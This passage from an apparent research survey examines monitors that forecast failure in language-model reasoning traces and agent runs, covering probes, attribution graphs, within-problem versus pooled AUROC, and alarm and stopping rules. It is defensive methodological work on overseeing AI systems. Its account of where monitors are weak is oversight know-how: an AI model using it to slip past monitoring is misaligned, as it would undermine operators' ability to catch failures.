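| Logic | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.53 |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| Grade-school maths | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The graph classifier is clearly best, but the linear probes are surprisingly weak. They used the average hidden state over the step, and on the logic task they had few errors to learn from because only 0.2% of steps were wrong. A better probe might close some of the gap. Even on arithmetic, a graph classifier set to catch 95% of the wrong steps would also flag 37% of the correct ones.

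The features that describe how the graph is connected matter least. Removing them lowered the arithmetic AUROC from 0.92 to 0.91, while removing those that describe how active and influential the nodes are lowered it to 0.88. The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. On grade-school maths, it scored 0.57 when trained on arithmetic and 0.44, which is worse than chance, when trained on logic.

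The team used a graph to correct one mistake the model made in evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7). After working out 5 + 9 = 14, the model multiplied by 7 too early. When the team switched off a feature associated with multiplication, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. The team corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak. These two examples are good evidence that individual features can cause errors, but not that the classifier usually detects such causes.

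This method judges steps that the model has already written and does not forecast the outcome. Zhao and colleagues avoided models that search and backtrack because such models' reasoning is harder to analyse. A wrong step is least likely to lead to a wrong answer in those models.

Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, made similar graphs for questions that a model answers from retrieved documents. The graphs for wrong answers had shorter chains of influence and fewer connections, and they depended more on a single node. A detector trained on the graphs was on average 11.5% more accurate than asking the model to judge its own answer. The detector needs a finished answer, so like the step classifier, it works only after the fact.

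### When wrong answers rely on the right facts

Aswal and Hudelot (2026), in *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models*, found a case where attribution fell in the same places in right and wrong answers. It should have fallen in different places if the failures came from relying on the wrong information. A diffusion language model starts with blanks and fills them in over many rounds, instead of writing from left to right. Their 355-million-parameter model answered questions that required chaining facts about made-up categories, such as "Every yerpus is a shumpus", and ignoring irrelevant facts of the same kind.

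They used integrated gradients, which needs no separate run for each part of the input. Let $a$ be the numbers at one layer when the model sees the prompt, $a'$ the same numbers when the prompt is hidden, and $F$ a score for the answer. The contribution of number $i$ is

$$A_i=(a_i-a'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_i}\big(a'+\alpha(a-a')\big)\,d\alpha.$$

The derivative measures how much the score would change if that number changed slightly. Averaging it along the path from $a'$ to $a$ makes the contributions add up to the prompt's total effect, $F(a)-F(a')$.

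The pair then measured how much of the support for the correct option came from the facts that lead to it. This share was 0.150 above chance in 286 successes and 0.138 above chance in 69 failures. It distinguished successes from failures with an AUC of 0.524. Because there were so few failures, the AUC has a margin of error of about 0.08, so the result rules out a strong signal but not a weak one.

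The measure counts only support for the correct option. If the pair applied it unchanged to failures, it shows that the evidence for the right answer came from the right facts, but it doesn't show what led the model to the wrong answer. The result also averages over the rounds, so it tests where attribution falls but not how it changes from round to round.

Aswal and Hudelot did follow attribution from round to round in another task, filling in a missing sentence in a story. They measured how much the model relied on the surrounding sentences. The AUC for distinguishing better completions from worse ones by this measure stayed between 0.49 and 0.53 throughout.

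Calculation errors can also leave little trace in attribution. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked why models wrote a particular wrong token instead of a right one. On benchmarks for coding, instruction-following and tool use, attribution to the input usually suggested an explanation. Most often, the model had given too little weight to a relevant word, such as "commas" in an instruction not to use any.

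Attribution graphs left many errors on maths problems unexplained. In one error, the model worked out that 1.0175 to the power of 20 is about 1.4, then wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. Knowing which words it relied on doesn't reveal what went wrong in the calculation. The dropped 6 in the pen trace could be the same kind of error. The explanations also cover a selected set of failures, because the team could find a suitable pair of tokens in only 17% to 41% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

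### Cost compared with a probe

A linear probe needs only a few thousand multiplications. Attribution always costs more, though how much more depends on the method.

| Method | Extra work | When the result is ready |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | One weighted sum | At any token |
| Tortuosity (Kang and colleagues) | Average the attention weights, then one weighted sum per region | After each step |
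| Match with real contributions (Kang and colleagues) | The same, plus extra runs of the model with regions hidden | After each step |
| Graph classifier (Zhao and colleagues) | Run a model with transcoders and trace influence backwards | After each step |

Kang and colleagues' shortcut takes about 2.1 milliseconds per token, compared with 150 for hiding regions one at a time. For a trace of 10,000 tokens, that is 21 seconds instead of 25 minutes, and it can run in the background while the model continues. But it requires a new estimator for each model, as well as the attention weights, which some of the fastest software for running models doesn't output.

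Graphs built with transcoders are much less practical. Zhao and colleagues consider that their method takes too much computation for everyday checking. Tan and colleagues add that such graphs are typically limited to short prompts and need new transcoders for each model. Their own graphs don't use transcoders and could handle agent tasks averaging more than 12,000 tokens of input, but they lose detail that may be needed to spot maths errors.

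So far there is little reason to compute attribution only to forecast failure. Of these five teams, only Kang and colleagues predicted from part of a trace whether it would end wrong. They did so on image tasks, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they didn't compare tortuosity with a probe on the same traces. Attribution may be more useful after a monitor that needs less compute has raised an alarm, because it can give an operator some idea of what the model was relying on then.

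## Checking that the signal is about the attempt and not the problem

Most of the AUROCs quoted so far are computed on traces pooled from many problems, so they mainly compare failures on some problems with successes on others. A monitor can score well just by detecting which problems are hard. This helps an operator decide which problems need more computation, but not which of two attempts at the same problem to stop.

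### Two tasks and twenty runs

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (EsfandyariDoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example involving a tool-using agent. The agent attempted two programming tasks from Django, a web framework, ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second only once. Suppose a monitor ignores what happens in each run and uses the task's failure rate as the risk score. Every run of the first task gets 0.1, and every run of the second gets 0.9. Pairing each of the 10 failures with each of the 10 successes gives 100 pairs.

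| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Which has the higher risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second task | First task | 81 | The failure |
| First task | First task | 9 | Neither |
| Second task | Second task | 9 | Neither |
| First task | Second task | 1 | The success |

Ties count as half, so pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.900. Within each task, all runs have the same score, so AUROC is exactly 0.500.

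This monitor's AUROC is slightly inflated because each run's own outcome went into its score. If each run is scored instead by the failure rate of the other nine runs of its task, pooled AUROC drops to 0.81, which is still respectable for a monitor that uses no information about the run itself.

### How little same-problem pairs count

Any pooled AUROC is a weighted average of two parts. If a model fails $P_u$ times and succeeds $N_u$ times on problem $u$, then

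$$A_{\text{pooled}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}},\qquad w=\frac{\sum_u P_uN_u}{\big(\sum_u P_u\big)\big(\sum_u N_u\big)}.$$

Here $A_{\text{within}}$ is the AUROC over pairs from the same problem, $A_{\text{cross}}$ is the AUROC over pairs from different problems, and $w$ is the share of pairs from the same problem. With several models, each combination of model and problem counts as its own $u$. In the Django example, $w$ is (9 + 9)/100 = 0.18 and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 81/82, or 0.988, so the formula again gives 0.900.

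The weight $w$ shrinks as a benchmark grows, because the number of same-problem pairs grows in proportion to the number of problems, while the total number of pairs grows with its square. If $M$ problems all have the same number of attempts and the same failure rate, $w$ is $1/M$. Problems that the model always or never solves lower $w$ further, since they add no same-problem pairs. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues studied one collection with ten runs on each of 500 programming tasks. Its $w$ was 0.00068, so more than 99.93% of the pairs came from different tasks. At that weight, improving a monitor from random to perfect on same-task pairs would raise pooled AUROC by only 0.0003 if its other comparisons stayed the same.

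Many of the probe studies use only one attempt per problem, so $w$ is zero and their pooled figures include no same-problem comparisons.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) already drew this distinction in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, where they needed confidence scores that could choose between finished answers to one question. They paired right and wrong answers to the same question and measured how often the right one had the higher score, which is the same quantity apart from ties.

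### Early warning in agent runs

EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues applied both measures to several large collections of agent runs. The biggest has 80,036 runs by three Llama 3 models on programming tasks. The team trained classifiers on features of the first few turns, such as message lengths, error words, repetition and the text itself.

| Turns the classifier reads | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC |
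|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| None (failure rate on the task) | 0.95 | 0.50 |

On 67,074 runs by a stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, within-problem AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 through the first 20 turns, although pooled AUROC was about 0.67. Monitors built by other teams did no better early on. EarlyEval, a system for stopping agents early, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent acted, but its within-problem AUROC after one step was 0.49 to 0.52.

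Linear probes on hidden states didn't help much either, averaging a within-problem AUROC of 0.51 on each of two other models. The hidden states may still contain an early signal. For one of the models, the data could rule out an AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not one of 0.53. The same hidden states encoded the length of the run so far and the name of the software project almost perfectly, so a probe could easily learn to identify the kind of task.

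The early monitors thus had within-problem AUROCs of about 0.50 to 0.55. When the team replayed recorded runs under token budgets, stopping runs early began to help only at an AUROC of 0.84 or more, far above that range.

The signal gets stronger as a run goes on. Among 63,657 Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, within-problem AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

The within-problem signal is also weaker for stronger models. Across 17 models on another benchmark, the rank correlation between capability and within-problem AUROC was −0.662. The weakest model had an AUROC of 0.832, and the two strongest had 0.444 and 0.490. These individual figures are rough, because there are only about 1,000 same-problem pairs in total, or about 59 per model. But the Llama models show the same trend on far more data, with an AUROC after ten turns of 0.636 for the 8-billion-parameter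 model and 0.569 for the 405-billion-parameter one. The models also differ in other ways, so capability may not be the cause. If the trend holds more widely, a monitor tested on a weak model will do worse on a strong one.

### Reasoning without tools

Forecasts for models that only write text have similar flaws. In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) trained a probe on Qwen3-8B's hidden states and reported an AUROC of 0.84 after just four tokens of reasoning. The data came from 1,500 maths problems with one trace each, so $w$ was zero. Half the problems were easy and half were hard, and the model got 85% of the easy ones and 32% of the hard ones right. A score based only on which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of about 0.77.

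Bulut (2026) reconstructed this experiment in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, using data that allow a within-problem test, which compares failed and successful attempts at the same problem. The public dataset has 256 attempts by a 7-billion-parameter distilled reasoning model at each of 128 maths problems. Bulut computed the hidden states for a subset of these attempts and trained the same kind of probe. The within-problem test used the 22 problems with enough failures and successes.

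| Tokens read | Pooled AUROC | Within-problem AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 (0.466 to 0.527) |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 (0.467 to 0.526) |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 (0.494 to 0.555) |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 (0.491 to 0.542) |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 (0.468 to 0.526) |

The probe matched David's result at token 4 but couldn't distinguish failures from successes on the same problem at any of ten positions up to token 512. Even its pooled AUROC dropped quickly. Bulut's explanation is that the hidden states of the first tokens contain a lot of information about the question, but this information fades as the model writes. Scoring each attempt by how often the other 255 attempts at the same problem failed gave a pooled AUROC of 0.981.

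The same method works with less data. Bulut scored 192,315 DeepSeek-R1 traces by the results of other attempts at the same problem. For 92% of problems, there was only one other attempt. The AUROC was 0.873, within the range of 0.79 to 0.95 reported in studies of hidden-state probes. It is therefore hard to tell from a pooled AUROC in that range whether a probe detects anything about the attempt.

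A probe trained on many problems might also miss a weak signal about the attempt because difficulty is easier to learn. To test this, Bulut subtracted each problem's average hidden state, which leaves only the differences between attempts, and trained a new probe. Its within-problem AUROC was 0.49 at token 4, 0.56 at token 32 and 0.52 to 0.54 after that, so there is a weak signal about the attempt.

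Bulut then trained a separate probe for each problem. At token 4, the probes worked well on 3 of the 22 problems, with AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92, but those 3 problems accounted for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. On two of the three, the failed traces were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had skipped most of the reasoning. An early monitor might catch that kind of failure.

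This is the best evidence so far on pure reasoning, but it covers one small model, one subject and only the first 512 tokens of traces that could run to 32,000. The experiment therefore can't show whether probes detect mistakes that the model makes thousands of tokens later. Bulut also computed the hidden states with a compressed copy of the model, which may have made a weak signal harder to detect.

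*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied whole traces from five reasoning models on AIME problems and graduate-level science questions, using token probabilities instead of hidden states. One of its measures is the gap between the log-probabilities of the most likely token and the twentieth most likely, averaged over the trace. When a right and a wrong answer came from different questions, this measure ranked them correctly 80.1% of the time, but when they came from the same question, it did so only 58.3% of the time. The pooled AUROC was 0.799, close to the different-question figure, because 99.05% of the pairs came from different questions.

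With only the first 1,000 tokens, the measure ranked questions by difficulty about as well as it ever could. But when it compared attempts at the same question, it did little better than chance on short prefixes, and the last tokens were the most informative. Even the tokens of the final answer gave an average within-problem AUROC of only 0.633, and stopping at that point saves almost no computation.

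The results also depended on the model. With the whole trace and every question weighted equally, within-problem AUROC was 0.67 for Qwen3-8B and 0.53 for GPT-OSS-20B. Equal weighting changes the average over all five models from 0.583 to 0.615, so within-problem figures from different studies aren't always comparable.

### A within-problem test of the 0.95 probe

In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, the source of the probe with an AUROC of 0.95, Yuan and colleagues generated five traces for each of 50 problems and compared the probe's scores for right and wrong traces on the same problem. They report Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average scores of wrong and right traces divided by the standard deviation. If the scores are roughly normal with equal spread, $d$ corresponds to an AUROC of $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The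 fourth column below uses this conversion, and the pooled figures are the cross-validation scores.

| Model | Problems with both outcomes | $d$ | Approximate within-problem AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 18 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 14 | −0.30 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

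The paper's text gives a range of 0.55 to 0.83 for the four standard models, but its table lists 0.13 for the 14B model and nothing above 0.69. For three of the four, the probe seems to detect something about the attempt, but for the 3B model, the conversion suggests that much of the 0.95 comes from differences between problems.

The distilled model is the only one trained to reason at length, and its right traces had higher risk scores than its wrong ones, the reverse of the expected effect. With 14 problems and a p-value of 0.447, this could easily be chance. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the model's high accuracy left too few problems with both right and wrong traces. That may be true, but the paper still has no within-problem evidence for the kind of model for which a monitor matters most.

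The test used finished traces, so even the positive results don't show that a probe can give early warning. Some of the effect may also come from traces that the token cap cut off. Using the risk scores to choose between attempts didn't work well either. The attempt with the lowest score out of 12 was right 62% of the time for the 3B model, compared with 56% for a random attempt, and 70% of the time for the 7B model, compared with 72%.

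### What can be forecast before reasoning starts

The most impressive accuracy figures come from forecasts made before the model has written anything. In *Stop Before You Fail*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained linear classifiers to predict whether a model would solve a question from its hidden state at the question's last token. On a mix of competition maths problems, with equal numbers of solved and unsolved questions, the classifiers were 97% to 99% accurate for four reasoning models.

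The four competitions have only about 120 questions in total, so a test set of one fifth holds at most 24. Accuracy was lower when training and test questions came from a single benchmark: 89% to 96% on Humanity's Last Exam and 70% to 89% on grade-school maths. But the classifiers did much better than simple alternatives. Predicting from the competition alone was 63% to 67% accurate, and predicting from surface features of the question's text was 56% to 72% accurate. The hidden state evidently contains information about difficulty that isn't in these features, and the team acknowledges that difficulty may explain part of the result.

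A forecast based only on the hidden state of the question can't distinguish between attempts at the same problem, however accurate it is overall. The model computes that state before it samples anything, so every attempt gets the same score and within-problem AUROC is exactly 0.5.

The experiment couldn't have revealed this limit, because the team always had the model take its most probable token and recorded one attempt per question. A question counts as "beyond the model's capability boundary" if that attempt failed. The model might solve some of those questions on most attempts with ordinary sampling.

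These forecasts are useful for other decisions. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* found that probes on a model's hidden states from before it starts writing pick up how hard a question is for that particular model, which differs from human ratings of difficulty. An operator with several models can use this to send each question to the one most likely to solve it.

### Checkpoints that reveal the final length

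Checkpoints set as a share of the finished trace can also inflate a score, because they depend on the final length. EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues measured this effect in Automata, another published agent monitor. Its AUROC was 0.630 at the 25% mark and 0.566 at a fixed turn where it had read about as much of the run. Predicting from final length alone gave 0.614. So about half of the monitor's advantage over chance came from information unavailable during a live run.

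*Stop Before You Fail* has a second monitor with this weakness. It counts confident phrases such as "exactly" and uncertain ones such as "wait", and Zhang, Fu and colleagues report high accuracy after only 2% of the reasoning. But the first 2% of a long trace contains more text than the first 2% of a short one, so it is more likely to include a "wait". The count may therefore partly reflect the trace's final length.

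Statistics on how hidden states move during a trace need a similar check. Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026), in *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, found that without a correction for length, these statistics mix the effects of difficulty and trace length. They were still linked to difficulty after the correction, so a within-problem test is still needed.

### Checkpoints that only long traces reach

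Fixed token counts avoid this leak, but short traces drop out at later counts. Suppose a benchmark has easy problems, which the model finishes within 2,000 tokens and usually gets right, and hard ones, which take 10,000 tokens and usually go wrong. At token 500, a monitor that detects only difficulty has a high AUROC. At token 5,000, only the hard problems are left, so its AUROC falls towards 0.5. Its accuracy may still be high, since predicting failure every time is now usually right.

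David's experiment shows how large this effect can be. The sample shrank from 1,500 traces at token 4 to 566 at token 512, and those remaining were mostly wrong answers to hard problems. All 566 had reached David's 512-token output cap. David attributes most of the probe's decline at later positions to this selection. This selection can't explain the early decline in Bulut's experiment, because none of the traces there had ended by token 128.

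One remedy is to compare the same traces at every checkpoint, as EsfandyariDoulabi and colleagues did with the runs that lasted at least ten turns. This shows whether the signal really grows. But the early figures then apply only to longer runs, and a live monitor can't be limited to those because no one can tell at turn one which runs will last that long.

### How to read a reported AUROC

- How many attempts does the study have per problem? With only one, the AUROC can't show that the monitor detects anything about the attempt.
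- Does it report within-problem AUROC, and on how many problems with both outcomes? With 14 problems, even a moderate effect can go unnoticed.
- How well does a score that never reads the trace do on the same data? The failure rate of other attempts is a demanding comparison, and one based on the question alone is easier to use in practice.
- Does each checkpoint come after a fixed number of tokens or turns, or after a share of the finished trace?
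- Are the same traces still in the sample at every checkpoint?
- Is the tested model about as capable as the one to be monitored?

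## Choosing when to raise the alarm

Even a monitor that can tell failing attempts from successful ones at the same problem outputs only a series of risk scores, so an operator also needs a rule for when to raise an alarm. Waiting longer tends to make the alarm more accurate, because the monitor has read more of the trace, but it also saves less computation.

### What an early or late alarm costs

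The simplest rule raises the alarm the first time the risk score $r_t$ reaches a threshold $\gamma$:

$$A=\min\{t<T:\ r_t\ge\gamma\}.$$

Here $T$ is the length of the trace, and $A=\infty$ if the score never reaches the threshold. Let $y$ be 1 if the trace would end wrong and 0 if it would end right. The expected cost per trace is

$$\underbrace{c_F\,P(y=0,\,A<T)}_{\text{false alarms}}+\underbrace{c_M\,P(y=1,\,A=\infty)}_{\text{misses}}+\underbrace{c_D\,\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot\min(A,T)\big]}_{\text{delay}},$$

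where $c_F$ is the cost of flagging a trace that would have succeeded, $c_M$ is the harm done by a wrong answer that gets through, and $c_D$ is the price of each token that a failing trace uses before it ends or sets off the alarm.

This way of weighing errors against delay comes from early classification of time series, an older field that tries to recognize patterns such as an abnormal heartbeat from as few measurements as possible. *Early Classification of Time Series. Cost-based Optimization Criterion and Algorithms* (Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea of classifying an incomplete series to a 2004 paper by Alonso González and Diez, and credits a 2015 paper by Dachraoui and colleagues with first adding the penalty for misclassification to the penalty for delay. Wald's sequential test dates from the 1940s, but it assumes independent measurements, and each step of a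 reasoning trace depends on the steps before it.

Suppose 300 of 1,000 hypothetical traces of equal length would fail. Two alarms each flag 10% of the traces that would succeed, but one goes off a quarter of the way through the trace and catches 40% of the failures, while the other goes off three quarters of the way through and catches 80%.

| | Alarm at one quarter | Alarm at three quarters |
|---|---|---|
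| Failures caught | 120 | 240 |
| Failures missed | 180 | 60 |
| Computation saved on failures, in full traces | 90 | 60 |
| Would-be successes flagged | 70 | 70 |
| Precision | 63% | 77% |

The early alarm catches half as many failures as the late one but saves more computation. If a false alarm does the same harm whenever it comes, the choice depends only on the traces that fail. Those traces use as much computation as 210 full traces with the early alarm and 240 with the late one, but the late alarm lets through 120 fewer wrong answers. The late alarm is therefore better if a wrong answer does more harm than wasting 30/120, or a quarter, of a trace. That is likely if someone will act on the answer, but less so if the trace is one of many in a majority vote. False alarms may also do more harm when they come late. Stopping the 70 traces that would have succeeded discards 52.5 traces' worth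 of work at three quarters, compared with 17.5 at one quarter. Whether stopping a flagged trace is worthwhile depends on how much computation a fresh attempt would take.

Unlike a failure monitor, a standard time-series classifier has to name a class by the end and is penalized for delay whichever class it names. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (Fahrenkrog-Petersen, Tax and colleagues, 2019), a study of alarms for business processes, points out that an early forecast matters there only when it predicts a bad outcome. It adds that waiting is riskier when the length of a case isn't known in advance, because the case may end before the next chance to act. Both points apply to reasoning traces.

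### Each look is another chance of a false alarm

A live monitor checks each trace many times and raises the alarm the first time a score crosses the threshold. If each check has a 5% chance of flagging a trace that would succeed, and the checks are independent, the false-alarm rate after $n$ checks is $1-0.95^n$. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates that this is 40.1% for 10 checks and 64.2% for 20. Consecutive scores on a trace are usually similar, so the real rate is probably lower, but it can't be below 5%. Similarly, Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, notes that a monitor that raises alarms on single tokens can flag only about one clean token in 10,000 if it is to flag only 1% of clean texts of about 120 tokens.

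The threshold should therefore come from whole traces. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a monitor of tool-using agents. It takes the highest score from each of a set of successful runs and sets the threshold just high enough that about 90% of these maxima fall below it. How well the resulting 10% limit on false alarms holds for new runs is a question of calibration.

Checking less often also reduces false alarms. Sourav and Balwani check each trace at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of its length, but a live monitor can't use this schedule because a trace's length is unknown until it ends.

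### Five alarm rules

| Rule | The alarm goes off when | What it mainly protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | The score reaches $\gamma$ | Too many false alarms, if $\gamma$ comes from whole traces |
| Time-varying threshold | The score reaches $\gamma_t$, which depends on the token count | Treating early and late scores alike when their reliability or usefulness differs |
| Minimum wait | The score reaches $\gamma$ after at least $t_0$ tokens | Unreliable scores from very short prefixes |
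| Repeated crossings | The score is at least $\gamma$ at $v$ checks in a row | Brief spikes |
| Learned stopping policy | A trained policy chooses to stop | Stopping just before much better evidence arrives |

A fixed threshold is hard to beat. *Early Classification of Time Series* (Renault, Bondu and colleagues, 2024) compared nine published methods with simple baselines, including a fixed threshold on the classifier's confidence, and the baselines often did surprisingly well. But the threshold needs to suit the costs of interventions and errors. In *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (2018), a threshold optimized for those costs did better on real business records than a fixed cutoff on the likelihood of a bad outcome.

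A time-varying threshold makes sense when the value of an alarm changes over time. Fahrenkrog-Petersen and colleagues give the example of a Dutch agency that pays unemployment benefits. The longer the agency takes to notice that someone has found a job, the more money it pays out that it may not recover. On several sets of business records, varying the threshold as a case progressed lowered the net cost. An operator monitoring reasoning traces might require a high score at first, when forecasts are weak, and again near the token limit, when an alarm saves little.

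A minimum wait is cruder, as *TEASER* (Schäfer, 2019) illustrates with hour-long recordings of the power used by microwave ovens. The burst of power that identifies a microwave comes anywhere from 5% to 50% of the way through. A rule that always waits long enough for the latest burst spends almost half an hour on recordings it could have classified within minutes. Language models also go wrong at very different points, so a minimum wait long enough to catch late mistakes would waste most of the chance to catch early ones.

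TEASER instead accepts a prediction only after several consecutive checks agree. If each of 10 independent checks has a 5% chance of falsely crossing the alarm threshold, requiring two crossings in a row cuts the false-alarm rate from 40% to 2%. The benefit is smaller when neighbouring scores are similar, because one false crossing is likely to be followed by another. Requiring consecutive crossings can also suppress a correct alarm. In the pen trace, the score reaches 0.65 after step 4, dips to 0.55 and then rises to 0.90. With a threshold of 0.6, there are never two crossings in a row, so the monitor misses the failure.

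A cumulative sum is more forgiving of dips. It starts at $S_0=0$ and adds up how far each score is above a reference value $k$, without ever going below zero:

$$S_t=\max(0,\ S_{t-1}+r_t-k).$$

With $k=0.5$, the sum for the pen trace is 0.15 after step 4, 0.20 after step 5 and 0.60 after step 6, so an alarm set at 0.20 goes off after step 5 despite the dip. Itkin tested a learned version of this idea on hallucinations in generated text. For the hallucinations it caught, it raised the alarm after 11 to 13 tokens, while a linear classifier that judged each token separately took 31. A nonlinear classifier that also judged each token separately took 18, so most of the gain came from better scores. At the chosen false-alarm rate, every detector missed more than two thirds of the hallucinations.

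All these rules use only the scores so far. A rule that looks ahead also estimates whether waiting would reduce the expected loss. Suppose that a quarter of the way through a trace, the risk of failure is 0.6, and that, measured in full traces, the loss is 1 for a false alarm and only the remaining tokens for a missed failure. Raising the alarm now has an expected loss of 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, and never raising it has an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, so a rule that compares only these two options raises the alarm. But if the risk will have risen to 0.95 by the halfway point for half of such traces and fallen to 0.25 for the rest, waiting until then and flagging only the high-risk half has an expected loss of 0.24.

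Achenchabe and colleagues estimate these future costs from how similar training series continued. Their look-ahead rules outperformed a leading rule based only on the present. A stopping policy can also learn to look ahead from experience, without explicitly estimating future costs.

### How far ahead to predict

The timing of an alarm also depends on what the monitor was trained to predict. Huang and colleagues trained monitors to predict, after each step of an agent's run, whether the run will end in failure within $H$ more steps. With $H=3$, only the last four steps of a failed run count as positive training examples, while with $H=\infty$ every step does. They trained a separate monitor for each horizon and set each threshold for 10% false alarms.

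Their lead is the average lead time over all failed runs, counting missed failures as zero, so it directly measures how much of the failing runs an operator could save. In the 1,000-trace example, the lead is 90/300 = 0.30 for the early alarm and 60/300 = 0.20 for the late one.

| Benchmark | Horizon, in steps | Recall | Lead | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 3 | 74% | 0.06 | 9% |
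| SkillsBench | 8 | 55% | 0.13 | 7% |
| SkillsBench | 24 | 55% | 0.27 | 8% |
| SkillsBench | ∞ | 70% | 0.56 | 10% |
| τ²-Bench | 3 | 100% | 0.17 | 12% |
| τ²-Bench | 8 | 99% | 0.26 | 11% |
| τ²-Bench | 15 | 86% | 0.38 | 11% |
| τ²-Bench | ∞ | 88% | 0.55 | 11% |

A longer horizon always increased the lead. Recall was lower at long horizons than at $H=3$ on these two benchmarks and on TerminalBench, but it rose from 51% to 66% on WebArena. Huang and colleagues suggest that a long horizon labels many steps as risky when the failure is still far off, which makes the labels noisier and a good threshold harder to find.

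A monitor with high recall can still be nearly useless if it raises the alarm too late. A simple anomaly detector caught every failed run on three of the benchmarks, but its lead was only 0.04 to 0.08. The $H=3$ monitor on SkillsBench also raises the alarm late. When it does catch a failure, an average of only 8% of the run is left, or fewer than 3 steps of a typical 32-step run.

The infinite horizon looks like the best choice on SkillsBench because its correct alarms come with about 80% of the run left, though alarms that early may reflect the task more than the attempt. SkillsBench has only 89 tasks, and every task in the test data also appears in the training data, so the monitor could learn which tasks usually end in failure. Huang and colleagues have not measured how well the monitor works on new tasks or agents.

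Precision-recall scores from different horizons can't be compared directly. On SkillsBench, PR-AUC rises from 0.59 at $H=3$ to 0.97 at $H=\infty$, but the score for random guessing also rises, from 0.09 to 0.77, because far more steps count as positive.

### Reading an accuracy-earliness frontier

Comparing two monitors at one threshold each can be misleading, because one may be set to go off sooner. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, compare monitors across many thresholds instead. For each threshold, they plot the monitor's accuracy against the average time of its alarms. They drop any point if another is better on one measure and no worse on the other. The remaining points form the accuracy-earliness frontier.

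In the 1,000-trace example, the early alarm classifies 750 traces correctly (120 failures and 630 successes), for 75% accuracy at time 0.25. The late alarm classifies 870 correctly, for 87% accuracy at time 0.75. Both belong on the frontier because neither is both earlier and more accurate than the other. An alarm at the halfway point with 73% accuracy would not belong on it, because the early alarm is both earlier and more accurate. A monitor whose frontier is better than another's at every time is the better choice for anyone who cares only about accuracy and earliness. If the frontiers cross, the choice depends on how much delay matters.

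Hypervolume summarizes a frontier as the area under it, and higher is better. With only the two alarms in the example, the best available accuracy is 75% from time 0.25 to 0.75 and 87% from 0.75 to 1, so the hypervolume is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.87 = 0.59.

Baidya and colleagues had three language models read whole failed cases from three sets of dialogues and two sets of agent runs, and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns got a high rating, and the first such turn came, on average, 59% to 84% of the way through. A monitor that learns to predict the final outcome from every prefix therefore trains on many examples that show little evidence of failure. The team added a component that learns which turns matter and keeps track of the strongest evidence so far. With a fixed threshold, this raised the monitor's hypervolume by 1% to 10%.

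Peak accuracy is a poor way to choose a monitor. On appointment-booking dialogues, the added component alone reached an accuracy of 81.1%, slightly above the combined monitor's 79.7%. But its evidence built up so late that its hypervolume was only 0.12, compared with 0.51 for the combined monitor.

The team then kept the combined monitor's forecasts and changed only the stopping rule. ALERT\* is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and FIRMBOUND uses time-varying thresholds. The team's own policy, α-STOP, has a setting $\alpha$ that an operator can change without retraining. It aims to maximize $\alpha$ times a reward for accuracy minus $(1-\alpha)$ times a cost for delay. These are the hypervolumes:

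| Data | Fixed threshold | ALERT\* | FIRMBOUND | α-STOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Appointment booking | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Persuasion | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| AppWorld (agents) | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| ALFWorld (agents) | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

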